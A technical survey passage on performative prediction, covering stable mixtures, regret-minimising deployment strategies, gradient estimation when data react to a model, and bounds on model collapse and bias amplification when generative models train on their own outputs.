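A difference in how the two results measure accuracy does not explain this. The hardness theorem measures the gap by gradients, as in the stricter condition above, while the online theorem measures it by risk. For a single model and a smooth, strongly convex loss, a risk gap of α implies a gradient gap of at most order √α, so finding one model with a small enough risk gap is also hard.

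A mixture has to meet an easier condition than a single stable model, which must be a fixed point of retraining. For a fixed alternative θ′, the mixture's excess over θ′ is a weighted average of its members' excesses, so one model's error can offset another's. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, but players with sublinear regret reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a random joint plan that no player would abandon for one fixed action.

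Mixtures also need far fewer than 720,000 deployments. Farina and Perdomo give a method that uses on the order of d ln(1/α), ignoring further logarithmic factors.

1. The learner deploys a model near the centre of the remaining search region and estimates the gradient g(θ) from a batch of fresh data.
2. It cuts away the part of the region that lies in the direction of the gradient, and repeats with a new centre.
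3. Once the region is small enough, it stops deploying and calculates weights for the models it has tried, so that no alternative does much better against the weighted mixture.

For 100 parameters and α = 0.001, d ln(1/α) is about 690. Each deployment needs a batch of order 1/α² examples, or 1/(γα) if the loss is strongly convex, and the guarantee holds with high probability. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when α is below 1/d, no method can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. They have in mind, for example, a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, even 690 releases would take more than a decade.

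All of this requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, which excludes neural networks and yes-or-no predictions scored by their error rate. Suppose a routing app can only predict "heavy" or "light", and drivers always prove it wrong. Any mixture of the two has an error rate of 100%, while one of the two constant predictions would be right at least half the time on the same data, so the gap is always at least 0.5. The flipping credit classifiers have a milder version of the same problem. For a borrower with p = 0.3, alternating between them is wrong 71% of the time, whereas always predicting repayment would be wrong 45% of the time on the same outcomes.

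### Deploying a mixture in practice

A mixture suits an operator that knows little about how people react, or whose decisions depend on a cutoff. Schools, for example, may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, which makes graduation rates jump at that point. An operator that already retrains on all its past data can use a mixture with few changes, by keeping its old models and drawing one at random when it makes predictions. Once the mixture is stable, no single model fitted to the pooled data would do noticeably better, so the operator has no reason to keep retraining.

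In return, the operator has to maintain many models, and two people with identical features can receive different predictions. A lender may find that hard to justify to a customer or a regulator. Its analysts must also pool the data from all the models before judging how well the mixture fits, because any one model may look badly wrong on the data it produced. The operator can't avoid the randomness by averaging the models' predictions, because people would then react to a different forecast.

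The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model drawn, as students do when a school acts on one particular prediction. Loan applicants who know the mixture may instead adjust their features before the draw, so the data depend on the whole mixture and may not match the average of the distributions D(θ) that the guarantee uses. Spillovers between people cause a similar problem, so a routing app would do better to draw one model for a whole city and keep it long enough for traffic to respond.

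The theorem also covers populations that remember earlier models, but its guarantee is weaker there. For these populations, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that the sequence of deployed models does nearly as well as the best fixed model on the data that arrived. There is no guarantee for a model drawn from that sequence later, because the population may have changed.

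When several firms' models shape the same data, previous results required the square root of Σ(ε_iβ_i/γ_i)² to be below 1. Ten firms with a ratio ε_iβ_i/γ_i of 0.35 each would violate this condition. If every firm uses an algorithm with sublinear regret, the mixture over rounds is stable for all of them without any such condition. But the mixture is over the firms' joint choices, so to reproduce it, competing firms would have to draw the same past round and all redeploy their models from it.

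A stable mixture can still have a high performative risk. In Miller and colleagues' example, the only stable model is the worst in the class. Training on all past data also approaches that model, and the learner's regret per round still tends to zero.

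## Deploying models to find the one with the lowest risk

Data from a stable model cannot show whether some other model would have a lower performative risk. Suppose the lender has settled on a forecast of 0.375, and 37.5% of its borrowers default. Three possible reactions fit these data:

| Default rate under forecast θ | Optimal forecast | Performative risk of the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
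| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.234 |
| 0.3 + 0.2θ | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| 0.15 + 0.6θ | 0 | 0.150 |

The stable forecast has a risk of 0.234 in every row, so the lender cannot tell from this figure whether it has almost nothing to gain or could cut its risk by a third. It has to deploy a different forecast to find out.

### Performative regret

Performative regret measures the excess risk of the models deployed during this exploration. Over T deployments, the expected regret Reg(T) is the expected sum of PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO). Ordinary regret, by contrast, is calculated with the observed data held fixed across alternatives.

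Finding a model with low performative risk can take far more deployments than finding a stable one. As an extreme example, suppose the loss is 1 − z, where z is how much a customer spends, and the models are all parameter vectors of length at most 1. Customers spend nothing unless the deployed model is within a distance r of some unknown θ*, and spending rises steadily to εr at θ*. On any fixed data, all models have the same loss, so every model is stable and every learner has zero ordinary regret. But only models near θ* have a low performative risk, and deploying models elsewhere doesn't show where θ* is. With k parameters, a learner may need at least r⁻ᵏ deployments to find it, which is ten billion for k = 10 and r = 0.1. By contrast, Farina and Perdomo's method for finding a stable mixture needs only about k ln(1/α) deployments.

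If Reg(T)/T tends to zero, the learner can also get a good model by drawing one at random from those it deployed, because that model's expected risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by Reg(T)/T. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, count regret per person instead of per deployment, since the search harms the people who face poor models.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

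A deployment of θ produces a sample from D(θ). The learner knows the loss function, so it can compute the average loss of every other candidate on that sample. For a candidate θ′, this estimates R(θ′, D(θ)), not PR(θ′), but sensitivity limits the difference:

|PR(θ′) − R(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ L_zε‖θ′ − θ‖.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses this inequality to derive lower and upper bounds on the performative risk of models the learner has never deployed.

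Suppose the base rate is 0.3 and the lender knows that L_zε is at most 0.2. The lender deploys a forecast of 0.3 and sees 36% of borrowers default. A forecast of 0.8 would have had a risk of 0.424 on these borrowers, so its performative risk is at least 0.424 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.324. The deployed forecast has a performative risk of 0.234, so the lender can rule out 0.8. Ignoring sampling error, the same calculation rules out every forecast below 0.22 or above 0.62. If the lender then deploys 0.5 and sees 40% default, it can rule out every forecast above 0.455.

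A bandit learner observes only the loss of the option it chose. After deploying the forecast of 0.3, it would have only that forecast's risk, 0.234, and the bound that performative risk changes by at most L_θ + L_zε = 2.2 per unit change in the forecast. Any untried forecast could still have a lower risk, so the first deployment would not rule any of them out.

The full algorithm allows for sampling error by working in phases.

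1. The learner sets a tolerance τ and chooses a set of models to deploy, such that every remaining candidate is within τ/(L_zε) of one of them.
2. It deploys these models in random order. Each stays in place until its sample is large enough, in proportion to 1/τ², to estimate every candidate's risk on that model's data to within τ.
3. After each deployment, the learner discards every candidate whose lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit by more than 2τ. It cancels any planned deployment that no longer has a remaining candidate nearby.
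4. At the end of the phase, it halves τ and starts again.

With high probability, every candidate that remains after a phase has a performative risk within 8τ of the optimum. Each deployment supplies fresh data, so the classical uniform bound applies, and the Rademacher complexity of the losses determines how large the samples must be. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that ruling out bad models before deploying them also protects people from being subjected to them.

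The learner must have a valid upper bound on L_zε before it starts. Suppose the base rate is 0.6 and the lender assumes a bound of 0.02 instead of 0.2. After deploying a forecast of 0.6, the lender would permanently discard the optimal forecast of 0.833.

### The regret bound and the zooming dimension

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the model class, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that Reg(T) is at most of order

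√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

Here d is the zooming dimension, an idea that Robert Kleinberg, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Eli Upfal developed for bandits in 2008. It measures how many models are nearly as good as the best one. Take all models whose performative risk is within 16L_zεs of the optimum and cover them with balls of radius s. Roughly, d is the smallest number for which the count of balls grows no faster than (3/s)ᵈ as s shrinks. (The exact definition counts balls separately in bands of excess risk, and the theorem uses a version that also leaves out models the algorithm discards during a phase.)

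The zooming dimension depends on the shape of the performative risk around the optimum. The table shows its value for k parameters and, for k = 10, the factor by which the number of deployments must grow to halve the bound on average regret.

| Performative risk near the optimum | Zooming dimension | Deployments to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to distance | 0 | 4 times |
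| Rises with the square of distance | k/2 | 128 times |
| Almost flat across the class | k | 4,096 times |

L_zε does not depend on how sharply the loss varies with θ. The learner can calculate that variation from any sample, so it has to explore only the change in the data. For a bandit learner, L_θ + L_zε replaces L_zε in the bound, and the zooming dimension can also be larger. Suppose L_zε is 0.01, L_θ is 1, and the class has ten parameters and a radius of 1. One deployment at the centre is enough to estimate every model's performative risk to within 0.01, apart from sampling error. A bandit learner would have to try at least 10²⁰ models to guarantee the same accuracy across the class.

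If people don't react to the deployed model, ε is zero and the second term of the bound disappears. The distribution is then the same for every model, so one deployment is enough to sample it, and the remaining √T term is the usual error from finite samples. The bandit learner still has to deploy many models, because it never uses samples from one model to score the others. However, its bound can be better when the model class is so complex that scoring all candidates at once requires very large samples.

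### When performative risk is convex

The number of deployments need not grow exponentially with the number of parameters if the performative risk is convex, because a learner that keeps moving downhill then reaches the optimum. A convex loss does not guarantee this, since θ also changes the data. Miller and colleagues add a condition called mixture dominance. For any fixed model θ₀, any deployed models θ and θ′, and any a between 0 and 1, it requires

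R(θ₀, D(aθ + (1 − a)θ′)) ≤ a R(θ₀, D(θ)) + (1 − a) R(θ₀, D(θ′)).

If the loss is also γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, the performative risk has curvature of at least γ − 2εβ, so it is convex when ε is at most γ/(2β). When everything is smooth, this bound comes from adding the terms in the second derivative of R(θ, D(θ)) along a line. The term from varying only the model is at least γ, and the term from varying only the distribution is at least zero by mixture dominance. The mixed derivative appears twice and is at least −εβ each time.

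The lender satisfies mixture dominance with equality because its default rate is linear in the forecast. At ε = 0.2 the formula gives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, the exact second derivative of the lender's performative risk. If the default rate is instead 0.15 + 0.6θ, the second derivative is −0.4 and the risk curves downwards. A lender that starts from a forecast above 0.75 and moves downhill then ends at 1, where the risk is 0.25, and misses the optimum at 0, where the risk is 0.15.

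The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the default rate were 0.8 − 0.6θ, ε would still be 0.6, but the second derivative of the risk would be 4.4. Miller and colleagues also show that for some reactions that shift or stretch the data linearly, the risk is convex however strong the reaction is. For example, if the outcome is normal with mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is (z − θ)²/2, the performative risk is (ε − 1)²θ²/2 plus a constant. This is convex for every ε, even where retraining diverges.

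It also helps if only part of the data reacts to the model. Lee and Zrnic show that if a share a does not react, the lower limit on the curvature rises to γ − 2(1 − a)εβ. When half of the borrowers ignore the forecast, the curvature at ε = 0.6 is 0.8 instead of −0.4.

Chen and colleagues study problems in which the performative risk is convex in the parameters of the data distribution but not in those of the model. Suppose a seller faces average demand φ = exp(−θ) at price θ. The seller's negative revenue, −θ exp(−θ), is not convex for prices above 2, but as a function of demand it is φ ln φ, which is convex everywhere. Their method searches over target distributions and looks for a model that produces each one. Regret over N people grows as N^(5/6), so halving the average regret requires 64 times as many people.

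### Estimating the reaction before optimising

Even when the performative risk is convex, the learner cannot compute its gradient without knowing how the data respond. Derivative-free methods deploy randomly perturbed models and move towards those with lower losses. According to Miller and colleagues, these methods need on the order of k²/α² samples to get within α of the lowest risk. Noise is part of the difficulty, because nobody can react to two models at once. Lee and Zrnic's two-model algorithm needs the exact risk of each model to keep regret to order k√T. With one person per round and no exogenous drift, their bound becomes √k · T^(3/4).

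Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for the linear shifts described earlier, z = z₀ + Mθ.

1. The learner estimates M from n data points, each collected under a different random model. It then deploys θ = 0 and collects n more points, which show the data without the shift.
2. It adds M̂θ to each of these points to simulate the data under any candidate θ, and finds the candidate with the lowest average loss. This stage needs no deployments.

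If the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters, the required sample is of order k/α. For k = 10 and α = 0.01, that is 1,000 data points instead of a million, ignoring constants. The bound on excess risk depends heavily on the confidence level because it contains a term of order 1/(δn), which is 20/n at 95% confidence. The method also deploys a different model for almost every data point in the first half of the sample, although k + 1 well-chosen models with enough data each would identify a linear shift.

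In a simulation of strategic loan applicants, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted far too strongly for the convexity guarantee to hold, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy. The researchers could not get useful accuracy from the derivative-free method despite extensive tuning.

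Jagadeesan and colleagues drop the convexity requirement for linear shifts. Their second algorithm keeps a confidence region for M and deploys the model that would have the lowest risk under the most favourable M in that region. Its regret grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the learner must already know the distribution of z₀ and be able to solve a possibly non-convex problem in every round.

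### Following the gradient of performative risk

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the reaction while improving the model. They assume that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as normal distributions, whose parameters f(θ) depend on the model in an unknown way. The gradient of the performative risk is then the sum of two parts:

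E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ ln p(z; f(θ))],

where p is the density of the data and both gradients are with respect to θ. Ordinary retraining follows the first part. The second part requires the derivative of f, which their method, performative gradient descent (PerfGD), estimates from changes in f between past deployments. It needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, and it makes them by ordinary gradient descent.

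For the lender, f(θ) is the default rate. Suppose forecasts of 0.3 and 0.36 produced default rates of 0.36 and 0.372, so the estimated slope is 0.012/0.06 = 0.2. At the forecast of 0.36, the first part of the gradient is 2(0.36 − 0.372) = −0.024, which on its own would lead the lender to raise its forecast. The second part is the slope times the difference in loss between a defaulter and a repayer, 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.056. The total is +0.032, so the lender should lower its forecast.

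In practice, noise could easily hide that slope, because its estimate has a standard error of 0.36 with 1,000 borrowers per forecast. This gets worse near the optimum, where the steps become shorter but the sampling error stays the same. The theorem by Izzo and colleagues therefore applies to an algorithm that stops once the gradient is small. It covers only a convex performative risk, a single parameter and normal data with a fixed variance. If f has an error of order 1/√n, the bound on the final gradient shrinks only as n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data per deployment.

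PerfGD can also fail to start. At a stable forecast of 0.375, the first part of the gradient is zero, so the initial steps move the forecast only through sampling noise and provide little information about the slope. An operator that has already retrained until its model is stable would have to vary the model deliberately to estimate the slope.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that deploys the current model and 2k altered versions at every step, with each parameter raised and lowered in turn by a small amount η. The algorithm estimates the derivative of f from the differences between the resulting data. The squared error of this estimate has a term of order η⁴, because the data may respond nonlinearly to the change, and a term of order 1/(bη²), because each version has only b samples.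 Choosing η = b^(−1/6) gives both terms the same order.

The guarantee covers many parameters, non-convex risks and common families such as normal, Poisson and Bernoulli distributions, provided that f is smooth. However, it ensures only that the method reaches a point where the gradient is small on average, which may be a poor local optimum. Reaching a gradient of size g takes on the order of k^2.5/g⁵ samples, the same order as a derivative-free method that does not use the known loss or distribution family. Using random directions reduces the factor k^2.5 to k², which again only matches the derivative-free rate.

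The evidence for a practical advantage comes from four synthetic problems. The new algorithm converged in all of them, including one where PerfGD stayed at its starting point because the first part of the gradient was zero. The plug-in method, which assumes a linear reaction, was fastest when the reaction was linear but stalled when it was not. A variant of the new algorithm that does less work per step, updating only one parameter's derivative at a time, also did well, although Hamaguchi and colleagues have no guarantee for it.

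### What each method requires

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The example has k = 10, α = 0.01, g = 0.1, d = 5, L_zε = 0.2 and L_θ = 2.

| Method | Main assumptions | Models deployed | Samples | Samples in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit learner | Known limit on L_θ + L_zε | ((L_θ + L_zε)/α)ᵈ | 1/α² per model | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Confidence bounds | Known limit on L_zε | (L_zε/α)ᵈ | 1/α² per model | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
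| Derivative-free search | Convex performative risk | Up to one per sample | k²/α² | 1 million |
| Two-stage method | Linear shift, strongly convex performative risk | Up to one per sample | k/α | 1,000 |
| PerfGD | Known distribution family, informative past steps | One per step | k^1.5/g⁴ | 300,000 |
| Deliberate perturbation | Known distribution family, smooth reaction | 2k + 1 per step | k^2.5/g⁵ | 30 million |

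The figures for the two gradient methods come from Hamaguchi and colleagues and are for normally distributed data with a fixed variance. They can be compared with the other figures only if the performative risk is strongly convex, because a small gradient then implies a small excess risk. For example, if the curvature is at least 1, a gradient of 0.1 means an excess risk of at most 0.005.

An operator that can justify a linear model of the reaction therefore needs far less data than one that knows only a limit on the reaction's strength. Confidence bounds become practical when that limit is small. If L_zε were 0.01 in the example, a few deployments would be enough.

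All the methods in the table assume that people finish reacting before the learner measures the result. If the lender measured too early and used a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.2, following the gradient would lead it to a forecast of 0.357 instead of 0.333. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends PerfGD to populations that adapt slowly and proves convergence for this case too.

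## Training on data the model produced

Text and images from generative models end up online, where developers collect them as training data for later models. A model's outputs then change the next training set even if nobody reacts to a prediction. If the model generates from the distribution p_θ, the distribution map for these data is D(θ) = p_θ. The developer knows this map and can sample from it, whereas a lender has to estimate how borrowers react. But developers usually don't know how much of a scraped dataset came from models, or which outputs people chose to post.

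The error to bound here is the excess risk on the original population, meaning the distribution of real data. Performative risk is a poor target because a model that always writes the same sentence predicts its own output perfectly.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Suppose the real data are numbers with an unknown mean μ and a known variance σ², and the model is a normal distribution with mean θ and the same variance. Under squared loss, the model's excess risk is (θ − μ)². Moving θ by 1 moves the outputs by 1, so ε = 1 and εβ/γ = 1. With unlimited samples, retraining would return the same θ every time, so all the error comes from finite samples.

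The first model averages n real points, so θ₁ = μ + e₁, where e₁ has variance σ²/n. If each later generation trains only on n outputs of the previous model, then θ_t = θ_{t−1} + e_t, with new noise of the same variance. After T generations the error is e₁ + … + e_T, and its expected square is

T · σ²/n.

This is the lender's recursion for inherited error with ε = 1.

If the data accumulate instead, generation T trains on T batches of n points. The first T − 1 batches have an average of θ_{T−1}, and the new batch has an average of θ_{T−1} + e_T. The overall average is therefore θ_T = θ_{T−1} + e_T/T, and the expected squared error is

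(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error.

The table compares these two schemes with some alternatives. Each entry is the expected squared error divided by the first generation's.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| n outputs of the latest model | 10 | 100 |
| tn outputs of the latest model in generation t | 2.93 | 5.19 |
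| Outputs of the latest model, doubling in number each generation | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All data so far, real and synthetic | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The original n real points only | 1 | 1 |
| All data so far, if every batch were real | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Accumulation limits the damage, but the synthetic data still do harm. After ten generations, the model has been trained on ten times as much data as the first one but has a larger error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism of accumulation and proposes weighting real and synthetic data differently.

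Replacement can also keep the error bounded if the sample size grows fast enough. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, show that for unbiased estimates it must grow faster than linearly in t. Biased estimates can require even faster growth.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the accumulation factor also holds for linear regression, where earlier work had found that error grows linearly under replacement. With d features and noise variance σ², the first generation's error is σ²d/(n − d − 1), and accumulation multiplies it by the same sum of 1/i². Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the π²/6 limit to a large family of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*.

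### Losing variety

A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can lose the spread of the original data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves this for a normal distribution whose mean and variance are re-estimated in each round from a fixed number of samples from the previous fit. The variance tends to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared Wasserstein distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

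The two results are compatible because a few extreme runs keep the expected variance constant while the variance in a typical run shrinks. When the mean is known, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The logarithm of that factor averages about −1/n, so after T generations the median variance is roughly e^(−T/n) times the original. For a model this simple, the effect the theorem describes is slow. With n = 1,000, the median variance falls by 1% in ten generations and by 63% in 1,000.

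Rare events can disappear much sooner. An event with probability 1/n has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of n. If each model simply reproduces the frequencies in its sample and its output replaces the earlier training data, an event that is absent once can never return. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, every event in the original sample stays in the training set. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) argues that long-run criteria are of limited use in practice, where training has few generations and a fixed amount of real data. It tracks exact counts because Gaussian approximations miss losses in the tails.

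### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. This reduced its perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue every 64-token passage of that text, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept no original data. The rise was small when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data and trained for ten passes instead of five.

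Sampling noise and beam search were both causes. The models produced their continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling, so each generation's data were less varied than the model's own distribution.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The model from each generation then produced a new dataset of the same size. For a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, the loss on held-out stories was 1.82 in the first generation. When the new data replaced the old, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the new data was added to the old, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth. Replacing the old data with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one gave 2.18, so the amount of data alone does not explain the difference.

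Models trained on accumulated data also took more training steps, so the fall from 1.82 to 1.74 does not show that synthetic stories are useful training data. In a test with a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56, and accumulation reduced it to 2.28 by the fourth generation. Training the first model for three passes over the real stories instead of one reduced its loss to 1.99.

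Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and details such as glasses became rarer in its images.

### When new real data keep arriving

In these experiments, all the real data came from the first generation. A developer that scrapes the web also collects new human work, mixed with model outputs that it may not be able to identify. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for normally distributed data in any number of dimensions. Every generation adds a batch to the pool, and the model treats all points alike.

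Let a_t be the expected fraction of batch t that is real data, and let w_t be the batch's share of the pool when it arrives. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if the sum of a_t·w_t over all generations is infinite. With batches of equal size, w_t is about 1/t, so any constant positive fraction of real data is enough. A fraction that shrinks like 1/ln t is also enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

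Convergence can be extremely slow, however. If a fixed fraction a of each batch is real data, adding n points to bring the pool to N multiplies any existing error in the mean by 1 − an/N. Old errors therefore shrink like N^(−a), and their squares like N^(−2a). New sampling noise contributes a squared error of order 1/N. The slower-shrinking term determines the rate, so the squared error falls like 1/N when more than half of each batch is real, and like N^(−2a) when less than half is.

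| Real share of each batch | Squared error shrinks like | Growth in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 1/N | 2 times |
| 20% | N^(−0.4) | 5.7 times |
| 10% | N^(−0.2) | 32 times |
| 1% | N^(−0.02) | 10¹⁵ times |

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves a bound with the same structure, in which the slower of two rates determines the overall rate and a logarithm appears when they are equal.

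Identifying synthetic data is therefore most valuable when most of the data are synthetic. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, if a developer could remove every synthetic point from a pool of a million points from batches that are 90% synthetic, the pool would be worth about a thousand times as many real points as it would with them left in.

They also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Image quality rose above its initial level whenever some of the new data were real, but never when all the new data were synthetic. When the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. Evidence about commercial models is weaker still. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, described the published evidence of collapse in recent releases as mixed.

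The reassuring result for averages does not carry over to every learner. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) proves that repeated empirical risk minimisation on contaminated data may stop improving, even when the learner only has to find a cutoff on a single score. Suppose the true cutoff is 600, the current model uses 620, and the model supplies 90% of the new labels. Nine in ten new labels between 600 and 620 are then wrong, so the cutoff that disagrees with the fewest new labels is again about 620. The paper also constructs two algorithms whose error tends to zero for any class with a finite VC dimension, given unlimited computing time.

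### Finite-sample bounds

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, bound the error of maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. Each generation adds n outputs of the latest model to the pool, and no new real data arrive. With d parameters, there are constants c and C such that if

n ≥ c(ln T + 1)² ln²(7dT/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the model after T generations is within

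C√(ln(4d/δ)/n)

of the true parameters. The bound does not grow with T, although the real share of the pool falls to 1/T.

The proof follows the derivation for the mean. Near the current model, adding batch t changes the parameters by about 1/t times a noise term. These noise terms are martingale differences, so the variances of the changes again add up to at most π²/6 times the variance of the first change. The curvature of the likelihood also depends on past samples. This adds a remainder term, which the condition on n keeps small.

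The result requires the log-likelihood to be smooth in the parameters. Without smoothness, Barzilai and Shamir construct models that learn well from real data but collapse in the second generation, even though the original data are still in the training pool. In their example, the model can place a very narrow spike of probability on a stray point. The first model is nearly perfect but gives probability of order 1/n to a region where no real data lie. With constant probability, at least one of its n outputs lands there, and the second model then puts a large spike on that output. They acknowledge that the construction is artificial, but it shows that accumulating data is not always enough to prevent collapse.

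Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, bound the gap between a learner's risk on the original distribution and its average loss on mixed data. A share a of each training set comes from the original real sample and the rest from the latest generator. The cost of distribution shift after i generations is at most

2M · d_TV · (1 − (1 − a)^i)/a,

where M is the largest possible loss. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest error that one round of fitting makes in the probability of any event. Each generation passes on a share 1 − a of the earlier shift and adds its own, which gives a geometric series. At a = 0.1, the last factor is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. As a approaches zero, it approaches i.

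Fu and colleagues cite results in which d_TV shrinks like n^(−1/4) for image generators, so halving this term takes 16 times as much data. With a million examples, a = 0.1, M = 1 and ten generations, the term is about 0.41, ignoring constants.

The rest of the bound depends on how much changing one original example changes the outputs several generations later. For transformers that label new examples from a prompt, Fu and colleagues prove that a constant share of real data limits this effect, but the required share can be very close to 1. For many generations and L layers, it is 1 − B^(−L), where B = (1 + 2b)e^(2b) and b limits the size of the attention weights. With six layers, at least 90% of the data must be real if b = 0.1, and fewer than one example in 100 million may be synthetic if b = 1.

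### Bias in data that a model has labelled

A feedback loop can also amplify a particular bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that label new examples, such as photographs that are tagged automatically before users post them. Unlike in general performative prediction, the distribution of inputs stays fixed, so only the labels can drift. In each round, people label a share of the new examples, the current model labels the rest, and all of them are added to the existing data.

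They track one statistic, such as the share of people in cooking photographs whom the labels describe as female. A training method is consistently calibrated to within δ if the statistic for the model's outputs differs from that of its training data by at most δ on average, whatever the labels in those data. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, the expected bias relative to the original human labels never exceeds

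δ/a.

If the training data have drifted by b, the model's outputs drift by at most b + δ, where δ bounds the drift added by one round of training. If fresh human labels make up a fraction a of the next training set and model outputs make up the rest, that set has drifted by at most (1 − a)(b + δ). This bound is no larger than b when b is at least (1 − a)δ/a. When b equals (1 − a)δ/a, the outputs have drifted by at most δ/a.

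δ depends largely on how the model chooses its labels. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable hospital photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, so δ is at least 1/3. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities calls two-thirds of the people nurses on average. This adds no bias, but raises the expected error rate from 33% to 44%.

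Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three settings, each with 80% of new labels coming from the model.

- In an image dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Accuracy improved because the dataset grew.
- In photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. This puts δ at 0.2 or more, so the bound allows a bias of 100 percentage points and is vacuous. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time.
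- GPT-2 completed sentences from web text for 13 rounds. With a form of random sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the calculated bound.

The last result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires a value of δ that holds for every set of labels the loop might produce, and the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone.

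The bound also averages over all possible runs, so it does not limit random drift in any single run. In the example of the mean, the model samples perfectly and δ is zero for the average output, yet under replacement the error in a typical run keeps growing.

### Selecting which outputs to keep

Beam search selects outputs as the model generates them. A developer can also filter outputs afterwards, which may add information that the model lacks. Suppose the model generates numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and a verifier keeps each output x with probability exp(−(x − c)²/18), so values near c are more likely to be kept. The kept outputs have mean 0.9θ + 0.1c. Training on them therefore pulls the model towards c as strongly as if 10% of the data came from a source with mean c and the rest from the unfiltered model.

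If c is 0.1 away from the true mean and each generation trains on 1,000 kept outputs, the squared error settles at about 0.015. Without the filter, the error under replacement passes that level by the fifteenth generation and keeps growing. Of the filtered error, 0.01 comes from the verifier's bias, which larger samples cannot remove. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a similar trade-off in linear regression and finds that the benefit depends on the number of synthetic examples and on the verifier's bias and selectivity.

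When users select outputs by posting the ones they like, the developer no longer knows the whole distribution map. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences change along with the outputs. It also cites work on several models that train on one another's outputs, where the effect of human selection on alignment can grow, shrink or reverse.
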